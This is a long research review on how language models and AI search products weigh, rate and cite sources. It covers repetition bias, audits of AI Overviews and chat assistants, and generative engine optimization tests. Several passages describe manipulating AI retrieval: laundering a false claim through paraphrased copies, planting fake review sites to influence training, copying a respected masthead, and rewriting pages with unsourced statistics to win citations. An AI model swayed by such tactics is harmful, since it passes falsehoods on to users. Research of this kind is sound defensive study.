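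The instruction was probably hard to follow because the model had to reply with a single letter, which left no room to list the sources and discard the duplicate before answering. A model that writes out its reasoning might do better, although models do not always act on their correct judgments. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured separately whether a model could tell that a proposed answer was wrong and whether it adopted that answer when solving the problem. On problems in propositional logic, models adopted between 93% and 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected. If the same gap exists for sources, a model could recognise a copy and still give it extra weight.

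Schuster and colleagues had more success with retraining, which greatly reduced repetition bias in one small model. They note that deleting duplicates would also have solved the problem in their experiment, because the copies were exact. But real pages rarely repeat each other word for word, and deleting every repeated claim regardless of its source would remove independent agreement as well as copies.

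### Invented facts and prior beliefs

Invented facts make the effect of a source easy to measure, but most searches concern things that the model already has some information about. Kawada and Kellis studied how outside evidence combines with a model's existing answer, in more than ten million trials on 12 models. One of their examples is the sum 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, with a calculator that wrongly reports 137. They describe the result with an equation for the odds between two answers:

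log(final odds) = w × log(initial odds) + effect of the evidence.

The number w is the weight the model gives to its initial view. A reasoner following the rules of probability would have w = 1. In the arithmetic tests, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models discounted their initial view.

Suppose a model initially considers 127 eight times as likely as 137, and the calculator's report triples the odds in favour of 137. With w = 1, the model would still favour 127 by 8 to 3. With w = 0.4, the initial odds shrink to about 2.3 to 1, and the same report makes the model favour 137. A source given only moderate weight can therefore overturn an answer the model had good reason to hold.

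Models accepted a wrong answer more readily when they had already considered it likely, so a false claim that matches a common misconception needs less support from its source. A description of the source also changed the models' answers, regardless of how plausible the answer had initially seemed. Schuster and colleagues found the same for invented facts, about which models had little or no initial view. When several pieces of evidence arrived one after another, their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects and depended on their order. The thirtieth copy of a claim should therefore add much less than the second, but diminishing returns alone are unlikely to make a model disregard additional copies entirely.

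Other features of the Schuster experiments limit how far the numbers apply to AI search. All the models were open ones, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and far more capable models now run in commercial products. The text was in English, the facts came in neat tables, and the researchers measured the probabilities the models gave to answer letters without letting them reason step by step or write a normal answer. The experiments never set more than two copies of a table against one opposing table. Sensitivity to sources does not seem to be limited to old or small models, since GPT-6 Sol completely reversed its answers when Zhang and colleagues swapped two sources' track records. There is less evidence on whether the newest models would be swayed by a plainly duplicated table. A deep-research agent faces a harder task, because it has to recognise copies that someone has reworded.

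### Copies that look independent

*Evidence Laundering* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that deep-research agents treat paraphrased copies of one false claim as independent support, according to *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026). A claim is "laundered" when it starts on one unsupported page and then appears on several others in different words. An agent that finds all of these pages can report that multiple sources agree.

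Zhou and colleagues proposed a provenance gate, a check that groups retrieved pages that share a "writing skeleton", the same structure beneath different wording. Suppose an agent retrieves nine pages about a dietary supplement, and eight of them open with a tired office worker, cite the same percentage and close with the same recommendation. The gate would count those eight as one source, leaving two sources instead of nine. Yang and colleagues report that this reduced the effect of the copies.

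However, the gate relies on copies sharing a template. Yang and colleagues tested it with false claims that had no common template, using a search agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. When the collection contained eight paraphrased copies of a false claim, the agent switched to the false answer on 58.8% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. With the gate, the figure was 59.4%. A check based on structure could also wrongly merge two separate laboratory reports because both follow a standard format.

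The copies in that test did much of their harm by filling the top search results, because the agent often stopped searching before it found the page with the primary evidence. When the agents did retrieve that page, eight copies misled them no more often than one. In the test with repeated tables, by contrast, models still favored the repeated claim even though the better source was always in view. The tables on both sides contained the same kind of unsupported statement, whereas the agents could compare unsupported claims with a passage from Wikipedia. An agent also saw only three passages per search, so it may not have read all eight copies. In Zhu and colleagues' deep-research experiment, one planted document did nearly as much harm as three, which also suggests that in some searches the number of copies matters less than whether the agent finds evidence against them.

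A better test of independence would check where the evidence came from. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) applies such a test to agents' answers. The grader traces each source cited for an answer's main claim to its "evidence root", meaning the interview, measurement or dataset on which the source ultimately relies. The citations pass only if they lead back to at least two different roots. Five newspapers reporting the same company press release share one root, however different their articles look. A newspaper that checks the claim with the company's customers adds a second root, even if it also quotes the press release.

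This rule is closer to the logic of the earlier calculation, but it is harder to apply than comparing wording. Many pages do not name their source, and a publisher running a campaign can invent separate interviews or surveys for each page. The grader would then find what appear to be several original sources, and only a check outside the pages could show that the interviews or surveys never took place.

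The same problem arises when an agent follows links between pieces of evidence, because several routes can lead to one dataset. *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of routes and the number of separate origins while keeping the content of the evidence fixed. Extra routes to the same evidence changed some models' conclusions more than others'. But they made every agent without special training spend a larger share of its steps revisiting material it had already covered, so redundant links can use up search steps even when they don't change the conclusion.

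## What models say when asked to rate sources

Researchers can also ask a model directly how credible a source is and compare its answer with a professional rating. This method scales to thousands of websites and shows what the model learned about publishers in training. Schuster and colleagues found that models' stated preferences usually exaggerate their actual ones, so the answers are a weaker guide to how a model will treat those publishers' pages.

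Most of the professional ratings come from two organisations, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (2022) describes NewsGuard's method, in which journalists score sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria. The criteria cover content, such as whether a site repeatedly publishes false material, and openness, such as whether it discloses its owners and labels its advertising. A site that scores at least 60 counts as reliable. MBFC rates outlets on factual reporting, credibility and political bias.

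### Ratings from memory

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, revised 2025), Yang and Menczer asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate 7,523 news websites. The models received only each site's address and had to give a score between 0 and 1, or −1 if they had no information about the site. Yang and Menczer compared the scores with a list that combined six sets of human ratings, including those of NewsGuard and MBFC.

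The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the models' average correlation was 0.50 with the human ratings and 0.79 with each other. The researchers suggest that the models agree because they learned from much of the same text. If so, a second model's agreement adds little confirmation, just as a copied report adds little to the original.

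Within each company's range, larger models declined to rate more sites, especially unpopular ones. Smaller models made more mistakes in a sample of 200 sites that the researchers checked by hand. Some models scored sites they had failed to identify. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is at aldf.org. *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* (Prama and Islam, 2025) also found that, even for Bangladesh's 20 most popular outlets, larger models often refused for lack of information and smaller ones were more likely to make things up.

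To test for political bias, Yang and Menczer subtracted human ratings from model ratings for 2,683 sites with left- or right-leaning US audiences. By this measure, seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites, while the other two, GPT-4 and o1-mini, showed no significant bias. When the prompt told the models to identify as a Republican, however, all nine favoured right-leaning sites.

### How models and people reach a rating

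Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the text of 2,286 news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models identified 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rates unreliable, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick also rejected 32% and 35% of the reliable ones (the incredulity error). The models wrongly rejected right-leaning outlets more often than others. The researchers think this reflects training data in which extremist language and misinformation often occur together, but they did not test that explanation.

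The homepage text made little difference. Gemini's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the address. GPT's scores were 0.79 and 0.77. The models could therefore have produced most of their ratings just by recognising the outlet. They may still have used the page when they had it, because an outlet's name and its content usually point to the same rating.

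The models also listed keywords to explain their ratings. They used terms about neutrality and transparency for reliable outlets, and "conspiracy", "misinformation" and the names of politicians such as Trump and Biden for unreliable ones. These keywords are indirect evidence at best, since a model can write a plausible reason that had no effect on its rating.

Loru and colleagues compared 50 non-experts with agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both groups chose five of six criteria, ranked them, read an Italian outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and then judged its reliability. Both nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. The agents consistently ranked ownership transparency in their top three, whereas people rarely chose it and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. On the 27 outlets that both groups assessed, the people's verdicts had little relation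 to NewsGuard's. The agents identified every unreliable outlet, but they also rejected 77% of the outlets that people considered reliable.

Loru and colleagues conclude that models substitute statistical plausibility for real evaluation, and they call the resulting illusion of knowledge "epistemia". Their experiment shows only that the agents had different priorities from untrained people, and that on ownership the agents' priorities were closer to those of professional fact-checkers. The procedures for the agents and the untrained people didn't include checking a site's claims elsewhere, so both groups had to judge factual accuracy largely by plausibility.

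### A credibility estimate inside the model

If a model can rate an outlet by name, it must have stored some association between that name and trustworthiness. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, looked for this association in vision-language models, which process images as well as text. They made screenshots of six neutral news articles, placed each under the mastheads of eight outlets, and asked, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" They scored the answers as follows:

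credibility score = log(P(Yes) / P(No)).

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, the average score ranged from +6.32 for the *New York Times* to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*. If yes and no were the only possible answers, those scores would mean a 99.8% and a 1% chance of yes. The order of the outlets correlated with MBFC's ratings at 0.88, but with only eight outlets the confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. The model rated the *Daily Mail* as credible, although MBFC gives it a low rating. Showing the model each outlet's logo with the name hidden produced a similar order.

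To locate the estimate, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on a *Daily Mail* page, copied its internal state at one layer, and inserted that state at the same layer as the model processed the same article under the *Enquirer* masthead. If this moves the *Enquirer*'s score toward the *Mail*'s, that layer carries the difference between the outlets. Copying from roughly the first 60% of the model's 28 layers had almost no effect. Copying at layer 19 moved the score 37% of the way to the *Mail*'s, and by layer 21 the answer had changed from no to yes. The effect began at a similar relative depth in InternVL3-8B, a model from another family.

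Liao and Cao conclude that the model forms its credibility judgment in layers 19 to 21. However, they copied only the state at the last position in the input, just before the model answers. Their result shows where that judgment starts to affect the answer, but the model could have retrieved it earlier, while processing the masthead.

The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, and found features at layer 20 that responded to trusted or distrusted outlets. Adding a low-credibility feature while the model processed *New York Times* pages lowered the score by 3.63, and adding a high-credibility feature for the *Enquirer* raised its score by 1.62. Neither change is large enough to reverse the model's average answer for that outlet, but both show that the features influence the answer.

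Liao and Cao also wrote two versions of each article, one with named sources and public records and one with anonymous sources and sensational framing. The four trusted outlets still averaged a positive score with the poor version (+1.58), and the four distrusted ones averaged a negative score with the good version (−1.00). In five of the seven models tested, the outlet counted for more than the quality of the evidence. They call this the source overriding the content. But they asked about the news source, so giving the outlet more weight than a single article is partly what they asked for. When they asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model's answer depended on the article and hardly at all on the outlet.

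Adding the low-credibility feature to the trusted outlets' poor articles lowered their average score from +1.58 to −0.76, which narrowed the gap with distrusted outlets by 41%. A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet narrowed it by 89%, although telling models not to favour any outlet had done little in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Altering the feature also lowers the model's trust in well-regarded outlets in general, and does not fix specific mistakes such as the *Daily Mail*'s rating.

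### Links as a standard

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) compared models' rankings of websites with PageRank scores instead of professional raters' judgments. PageRank measures how many other pages link to a site and how important those pages are. Five open models ranked sites from different PageRank levels, drawn from a set of 10,000. The rankings by the largest model, Qwen3-32B, had a correlation of 0.75 with PageRank when it saw only the sites' names. Adding text from the sites usually made the rankings of whole lists worse, but it helped when a model compared two sites with similar scores. PageRank is based on links, so there is no strong reason to expect a page's text to predict it.

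Yao and colleagues also tested whether judging authority leads to better answers. They wrote 120 yes-or-no questions and collected ten web pages for each, from a mix of sites with high and low PageRank. Qwen3-14B answered 58.3% of the questions correctly with all ten pages. Its accuracy rose to 76.7% when it read only the page whose address it had rated most authoritative, but fell to 51.7% when it read only the page it had rated most relevant. All five models did better with only the page they had rated most authoritative than with all ten. The questions covered subjects such as medicine, where the researchers expected obscure sites to mislead, so the benefit could be smaller on other subjects. The researchers acknowledge that PageRank can place a respected specialist blog below a general news aggregator.

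### What agreement with raters proves

Some studies find that models agree with professional raters much more closely than Yang and Menczer found. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compared three open models' ratings with MBFC's and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for 27 American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for 20 German ones. The choice of outlets probably explains part of the difference. The 2026 study used outlets prominent enough to appear in national opinion surveys, while Yang and Menczer's list included thousands of minor sites.

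High agreement could also come from memorization. Wenzel Neves and colleagues searched the models' explanations for the names of the ratings used as a standard. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b mentioned MBFC or AllSides, a site that rates media bias, in 1.8% of its explanations. Llama 3.3 did so in 0.04%, and Mixtral never did, though a model can learn from a rating without naming it. A model that repeats MBFC's ratings may still be useful to someone without access to them, but its agreement with MBFC doesn't show whether it can evaluate a source itself.

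The ratings themselves are open to dispute. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) cites earlier research that found a correlation of 0.81 between MBFC's and NewsGuard's ratings, so the scores don't simply reflect one organisation's opinions. But the two organisations could still share the same assumptions, and parts of the public disagree with them. Wenzel Neves and colleagues compared MBFC's ratings of American outlets with voters' trust in those outlets. The correlation was 0.72 for Democrats, 0.77 for Independents and −0.47 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was not statistically significant. In Germany, it was 0.86 among people who agree with the mainstream media and close to zero among those who reject it.

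A model that matched MBFC perfectly would therefore seem biased to many Republicans. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent left-leaning bias of models may be agreement with experts. That cannot explain the bias Yang and Menczer found, which remained after they subtracted the human ratings. But if the human ratings themselves favour one side, subtracting them would miss that part of the bias. The opinion surveys don't show whether the ratings favour one side, because they measure trust in outlets rather than accuracy.

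Liao and Cao describe MBFC as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. Wenzel Neves and colleagues found MBFC ratings for only 20 of the 40 outlets in their German survey, and they warn that its left-right scale was designed mainly for American politics.

### Sites without a reputation

Models have nothing to recall about a new site. Eldifrawi and colleagues tested 60 sites using articles published after the release of Llama 3.3, including 30 sites that had not existed before then. GPT-5.5, rating the sites from memory as low, medium or high in credibility, matched MBFC 55.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers' own system matched MBFC 92% of the time without access to the sites' names. It used Llama 3.3 to check each article for false claims, bias and propaganda, with Google results as evidence, and combined the results into a rating, giving recent articles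 more weight.

The comparison favours their system somewhat, because it had learned from MBFC's ratings of 240 other sites and GPT-5.5 had no such examples. Still, it shows that a site's articles can partly replace its reputation as a basis for rating it. The system was less reliable when it had few articles to assess. It rated Fox News highly based on one neutral article, whereas MBFC rates the outlet low. A patient publisher could exploit this kind of rating. If a site published 20 accurate articles and one false one in a year, the false one would be less than 5% of that year's record.

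Conversely, a model may recall a reputation that belongs to someone else, as happened by accident with aldf.com. Liao and Cao point out that a masthead in an image doesn't prove where an article came from, so a copied one could give a weak story a respected newspaper's credibility. Yang and Menczer suggest that someone could set up fake sites that review news sources, hoping that future models will learn from them during training.

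## Audits of what deployed AI search cites

Audits count the citations in AI search answers, because a model's rating of a site doesn't show how often a product built on that model will cite it. Researchers put a fixed set of questions to one or more products and save each answer with the addresses it cites. They can then compare those addresses with ordinary search results or with a second run, look up ratings of the cited sites, and check whether the cited pages support the answer.

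The choice of queries affects every number that follows. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) got one for 51.5% of a representative sample of users' searches. The gap is wider for politics, where Overviews appeared for 7.5% of the trending political searches and 93.8% of Grossman and colleagues' queries about politicians. Neither figure is a general rate for political searches, because Google shows Overviews far more often for questions (64.7% in Xu and colleagues' data) than for other searches (9.5%), and Grossman and colleagues' queries about politicians all asked what the person was known for.

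Most audits measure the overlap between two lists of sources with Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = sources that appear in both lists ÷ different sources in the two lists combined.

If two lists of ten sources have three in common, they contain 17 different sources in total, so their similarity is 3/17, or 0.18, even though 30% of each list appears in the other.

### Overlap with ordinary search results

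In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries, from shopping keywords to debate questions, through Google Search, AI Overviews and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model with Google's search tool. All three returned sources for 7,439 of the queries. For those queries, the average similarity between the sources was 0.18 for Overviews and ordinary search, 0.16 for Gemini and ordinary search, and 0.11 for Overviews and Gemini. The last figure is the most surprising because a Gemini model also writes the Overviews.

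In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) sent 4,706 queries to Google Search and five AI search systems from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. On average, 53% of the domains that AI Overviews cited were outside Google's top ten ordinary results for the same query, and 27% were outside the top 100. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern half a year later, with 52% of cited domains missing from the first ten links and 29.8% from the entire first page.

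Different companies' products overlap even less in the pages they cite. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared four engines using containment, the share of the shorter list that also appears in the longer one, so that a difference in list length could not lower the result. The average was 0.021, or about one page in fifty.

Low overlap can have causes other than the model rejecting the top results. Ordinary search engines also return different results from each other. On a sample of 100 queries, Grossman and colleagues found less overlap between Google and Bing than they had found between Google Search and either of Google's AI products. Another possible cause is query fan-out, in which the product generates its own queries. A page that ranks 150th for the user's words might rank first for one of those queries, and an auditor who searches only for the user's words will not see that.

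### Who made the choice

Sometimes an AI search tool doesn't cite a site because the site's owner has blocked it. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including Reuters, the BBC, the *New York Times* and *Nature*, although both Google Search and Overviews returned each of them for at least 20 queries. All 21 had blocked Google-Extended, a control that lets sites keep their content out of Gemini's training and answers. Someone who saw only Gemini's citation counts could easily have concluded that the model rates Reuters as unreliable. The block does not apply to Overviews, yet Overviews also cited blocking sites less than ordinary search did, and the researchers could not explain why.

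Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Generative Engine Optimization* that AI search for products strongly favours "earned" media (independent reviews and news coverage) over companies' own sites and social media. In the same team's *Navigating the Shift* (2026), which covered 300 queries about consumer electronics, earned media made up 41% of Google's results, compared with 65% of citations from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 57% from GPT-4o, 50% from Perplexity and 46% from Gemini. Social media made up 34% of Google's results but only 1% of Claude's citations and 8% of GPT-4o's.

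The preference depended on what the user wanted. When users asked for a comparison, such as the best headphones under $200, earned media made up 59% to 86% of the AI products' citations. When they asked about buying a particular item, companies' own sites made up 52% to 68%. Citation counts can't show whether the models trust independent reviewers more or cite reviews because those pages are the most likely to compare several products.

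Part of an answer may also come from outside the retrieved pages. In another test, the team gave GPT-4o retrieved snippets and asked it to rank well-known products, such as SUVs. On average, 16% of the names in its rankings appeared in none of the snippets. The model had evidently added them from its training, so a company could appear in such a list even if none of the cited pages mentioned it.

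### The same question asked twice

Citations also change from day to day when the question stays the same. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, put 32 German-language questions about consumer topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity from Switzerland over 45 to 46 days. The similarity between one day's sources and the next day's averaged 0.34 to 0.42, depending on the topic. Two lists of equal length with a similarity of 0.35 share about half their sources, so the paper overstates the turnover when it interprets that value as about 65% of sources changing overnight.

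To find out how much of the daily variation came from changes on the web, the researchers also repeated each question up to ten times in close succession. The citations were no more similar than they had been from day to day, scoring 0.32 to 0.43, even though the researchers left out runs without citations, which would have lowered the scores. Most of the daily variation therefore seems to come from randomness within the products. Same-day similarity also varied by product, averaging from 0.23 for ChatGPT to 0.51 for Gemini, and by question, with some above 0.8 and others below 0.2.

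Ordinary search gives more consistent results than AI search. When Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same time, the similarity between the two sets of results was 0.78 for Google Search, 0.66 for Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. They also tested trivial edits to the queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's". On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, agreement between the results for the original and edited queries was lower than agreement between two identical runs, by 29% for Overviews, 14% for ordinary search and 4% for Gemini. The edits made little difference to Gemini because its results already varied so much.

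Over longer periods, the products themselves change. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months and found a similarity of 0.45 for ordinary results and 0.18 for Overviews. The Overview figure is far below the 0.66 that Grossman and colleagues measured for simultaneous runs, so randomness alone probably doesn't explain the change, although the two studies used different queries. The average number of links in an Overview also fell from 8.4 to 7.2. An audit's exact figures can therefore be out of date by publication. Several audits described here tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since followed with several newer generations.

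A change of sources matters less if the new pages contain the same information, and Kirsten and colleagues found that answers covered much the same topics two months later. The conclusions were less stable. The researchers asked questions that could be answered yes, no or mixed, then asked them again five minutes later. The verdict changed for 9% to 27% of questions, depending on the system, even though the researchers had set temperature, which controls randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero where they could. For example, an Overview first denied that the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, then said that it does.

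Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs per question to estimate how often a brand appears, and eight for sources, but that is still too few for some purposes. If a product cites a page in half of its answers, an estimate from eight independent runs has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, and reducing that to 10 would take 25 runs. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) finds that confidence intervals 5 to 7 points wide are common for a site's share of citations. A 3-point rise in that share after a publisher rewrites a page may therefore be random variation.

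### How credible the cited sites are

Auditors usually judge source quality by looking up each site in a list of ratings. Xu and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all the links on the first page of results. But an earlier audit by Aral and colleagues found that Overviews cite less credible sources than ordinary search returns.

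Much of the gap between Overviews and ordinary search comes from links that few people reach. The first page of search results contained about 32 links on average, and half of the links led to platforms for user-generated content, such as Facebook and YouTube, compared with 14% of Overview citations. When Xu and colleagues counted only the first three links for each query, ordinary search scored slightly higher than Overviews, at 0.753 against 0.736. These scores leave out unrated sites, which made up 40% of Overview citations and 51% of search links.

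Grossman and colleagues found small differences in source credibility on their questions about politicians. MBFC rated roughly half of the sources. It gave a medium or low credibility rating to 10.6% of the rated sources from ordinary search, 11.4% of those from Overviews and 15.0% of those from Gemini.

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four assistants on harder material, using 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. The claims covered health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues, and were entered through the assistants' ordinary web interfaces. The researchers rated the cited sites using MBFC and their own categories for government, research and other sites. The first two columns of figures are shares of the rated sources, and the remaining sources had mixed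 ratings.

| Assistant | Credible | Not credible | Sources per answer | Answers citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |

The last column depends partly on how many sources an assistant cites. GPT-5 cited more than three times as many per answer as Perplexity, so it had more chances to include a bad one. 85.8% of GPT-5's sources were credible with its thinking mode on, compared with 69.8% with it off. The researchers also worded each claim in two ways, as a fact-checker would and as someone who already believed it would. The believer's wording raised GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources from 1.8% to 2.7%, but had little effect on the other assistants.

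The shares of credible sources may be higher than they would be for everyday questions, because every claim came from a published fact-check. A reliable article on each claim therefore already existed, which would not be the case for a newly invented claim. Fact-checking sites supplied 16% to 35% of citations, depending on the assistant.

A site's rating also doesn't show who or what wrote a particular page. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search products and ran the text of the cited pages through an AI-text detector. According to Martinez, the detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 pages as AI-generated, while 27.1% of the cited addresses yielded no text to test. The result depends on a single detector. If it caught every AI-written page but also wrongly flagged 5% of those written by people,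 the true share would be nearer 12%. An AI-written page can also be accurate, although one that only paraphrases other pages adds no independent evidence.

### Whether the cited page supports the claim

Even a highly rated page may not contain what the answer attributes to it. Xu and colleagues used a language model to split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with all the pages its Overview cited. They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked proper support: 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% concerned points on which the cited pages disagreed. One Overview stated that Artemis II orbits the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would only loop around it.

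Two people who rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts agreed with 98. Missing pages create more uncertainty, because the researchers did not collect text from social media or video sites. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the unsupported share, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them. Support was highest on health, at 94.8% of claims. Support had little to do with how credible the sources were, so choosing better sites would not be enough to fix the problem of unsupported claims.

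A claim can also be false even when a cited source supports it. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner and got an Overview saying that Paul had won. Only one of the several sources it cited reported that result, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. Checking the answer against its cited pages would have missed the error.

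Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, tested whether the source was suitable as well as whether it supported the claim. They use the term in their title for citations that lead to a real page but still mislead. They put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask for expert advice on subjects from medicine to programming, to ten models from five companies. After fetching as many of the cited pages as they could, they had 761,495 citations to assess. GPT-4o-mini classified each one, and the researchers scored it from 1 to 5 in three respects, counting 1 or 2 as a failure:

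- **Fidelity** is how accurately the sentence reflects the page. 30.6% of citations failed.
- **Suitability** is whether that type of site is credible enough for the subject. 27.1% failed.
- **Alignment** is whether the page's purpose fits the question. A promotional page cited for a factual question would fail, as 5.1% of citations did.

The fidelity figure is nearly three times the unsupported share that Xu and colleagues found, but the two studies counted different things. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any of the Overview's sources supported it, whereas Seo and colleagues compared each sentence with each of its sources separately. If a sentence combines one fact from each of two pages, both citations could score poorly even though the pages together fully support it. The studies also covered different products and subjects.

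Models that did well on fidelity often did badly on suitability. GPT-5, which drew heavily on official sites, had a suitability failure rate of only 8.0%, but 42.3% of its citations failed on fidelity. Claude Haiku's failure rates were 30.1% on suitability and 12.3% on fidelity. However, suitability is judged by the category of source, so a personal blog cited on a medical question fails even if a specialist wrote it and every statement in it is correct.

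Differences between companies accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality between models. Seo and colleagues take this as a sign that the companies' search systems matter more than the models' abilities. That is plausible, but each company supplies its model, the model's training and the search tool together, so comparing five companies cannot separate the effects of the three.

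The paper also states that up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation (its introduction gives 90%). The researchers studied answers, not users, and a high figure is almost inevitable when answers average about 11 citations each. If failures were independent, even Claude Haiku's fidelity failure rate of 12.3% would leave about three-quarters of such answers with at least one bad citation.

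### A curated archive against the open web

The audits above rely on site ratings or a language model's verdicts. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) had five experts judge the sources instead. They tested Evrópuvefurinn, a publicly funded University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. The test took place before the service's relaunch for Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming membership talks. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from an archive of about 670 articles by experts and once by searching the web.

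The experts flagged at least one source in 65 (35%) of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed, almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the archive's articles far less often, and only for being out of date. However, the archive often had nothing on the question, and the model then abstained. This was partly because the archive's articles date from 2011 to 2013. An archive that its editors kept up to date would cover more of the 2026 debate, but would require continual work by experts.

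The web version already had instructions to prefer reputable sites and avoid blogs and partisan pages. In a separate test, adding a list of trusted domains to the instructions raised those domains' share of citations only from 12% to 21%. None of the system's 287 web-search answers cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. The count doesn't show whether the model passed over RÚV's pages or never received them. Web answers that were fluent and addressed the question well were no more likely than the others to rest on sources the experts trusted, so readers would have had little warning of a poor source.

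## Laboratory tests of pages rewritten to be cited

Laboratory tests can show whether different wording would earn a page more citations, which an audit that counts a product's citations can't. Researchers rewrite one page, keep the rest of the material the same and compare the answers. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind in *GEO* (2023), which gave generative engine optimization its name.

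The researchers used 1,000 questions from a benchmark of 10,000. For each question, they gave the text of Google's top five results to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which wrote an answer with a citation after each sentence. They then chose one of the five pages at random, had GPT-3.5 rewrite it in nine ways, and generated a new answer with each version in place of the original. Four of the rewrites added either quotations, statistics, references or keywords from the question. The other five made the wording more authoritative, fluent, simple, technical or unusual.

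The main measure was the page's share of the answer, with earlier sentences counting for more:

weight of a sentence = number of words × e^(−position ÷ number of sentences).

If a sentence cites several pages, each page gets an equal share of its words. A page's score is its share of the total weight of all the pages. For example, if an answer had five equally long sentences, each citing a different page, the first page would get 28.7% and the last 12.9%. The weighting assumes that people pay more attention to the top of an answer, but the study did not test this with human readers.

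### Where "up to 40%" comes from

Before any rewriting, the chosen page had an average share of 19.3%, close to the one-fifth that chance would give it. With added quotations, the best of the nine methods, its share rose to 27.2%. The relative increase is

(27.2 − 19.3) ÷ 19.3 = 0.41, or 41%.

The paper's abstract describes this as a boost in visibility of "up to 40%". Martinez notes that people often repeat the figure as a general promise that a page will rank highly in ChatGPT. The page's share of an answer rose by 7.9 percentage points, while the other four pages lost share. The figure doesn't show whether a search engine would find the page, because the researchers gave the model all five pages. It also doesn't measure clicks or sales.

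Adding statistics raised a page's share of the answer to 25.2%, improving its fluency raised it to 24.7%, and adding references raised it to 24.6%. Extra keywords lowered it to 17.7%. An authoritative tone brought it to 21.3%, which the researchers did not consider a significant improvement. References did not help pages in ConflictingQA, but that experiment measured which side the model took, not how much of the answer a page filled.

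Some of the gains may also depend on making things up. In one of the paper's examples, the rewriting added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to a page about robots and jobs, without giving a source. The page's visibility rose by 65.5%. As Martinez points out, the study did not strictly require added statistics and references to be true. A publisher that adds only figures it can support might have fewer to add and gain less visibility.

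Aggarwal and colleagues also applied the same method to all five pages at once. When every page added references, the page Google ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility, while the top-ranked page lost 30.3%. The researchers saw this as a way for small sites to compete with large companies. However, a page ranked fifth already outranks almost every other page on the subject, and a small business on the third page of search results would not have been in the test.

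A further test ran 200 of the questions on Perplexity. Quotations raised the page's share from 24.1% to 29.1%. The researchers could not tell Perplexity which web addresses to use, so they uploaded the pages as files. The test shows that the effect was not confined to GPT-3.5, but it also left out the search.

### More words or an earlier citation

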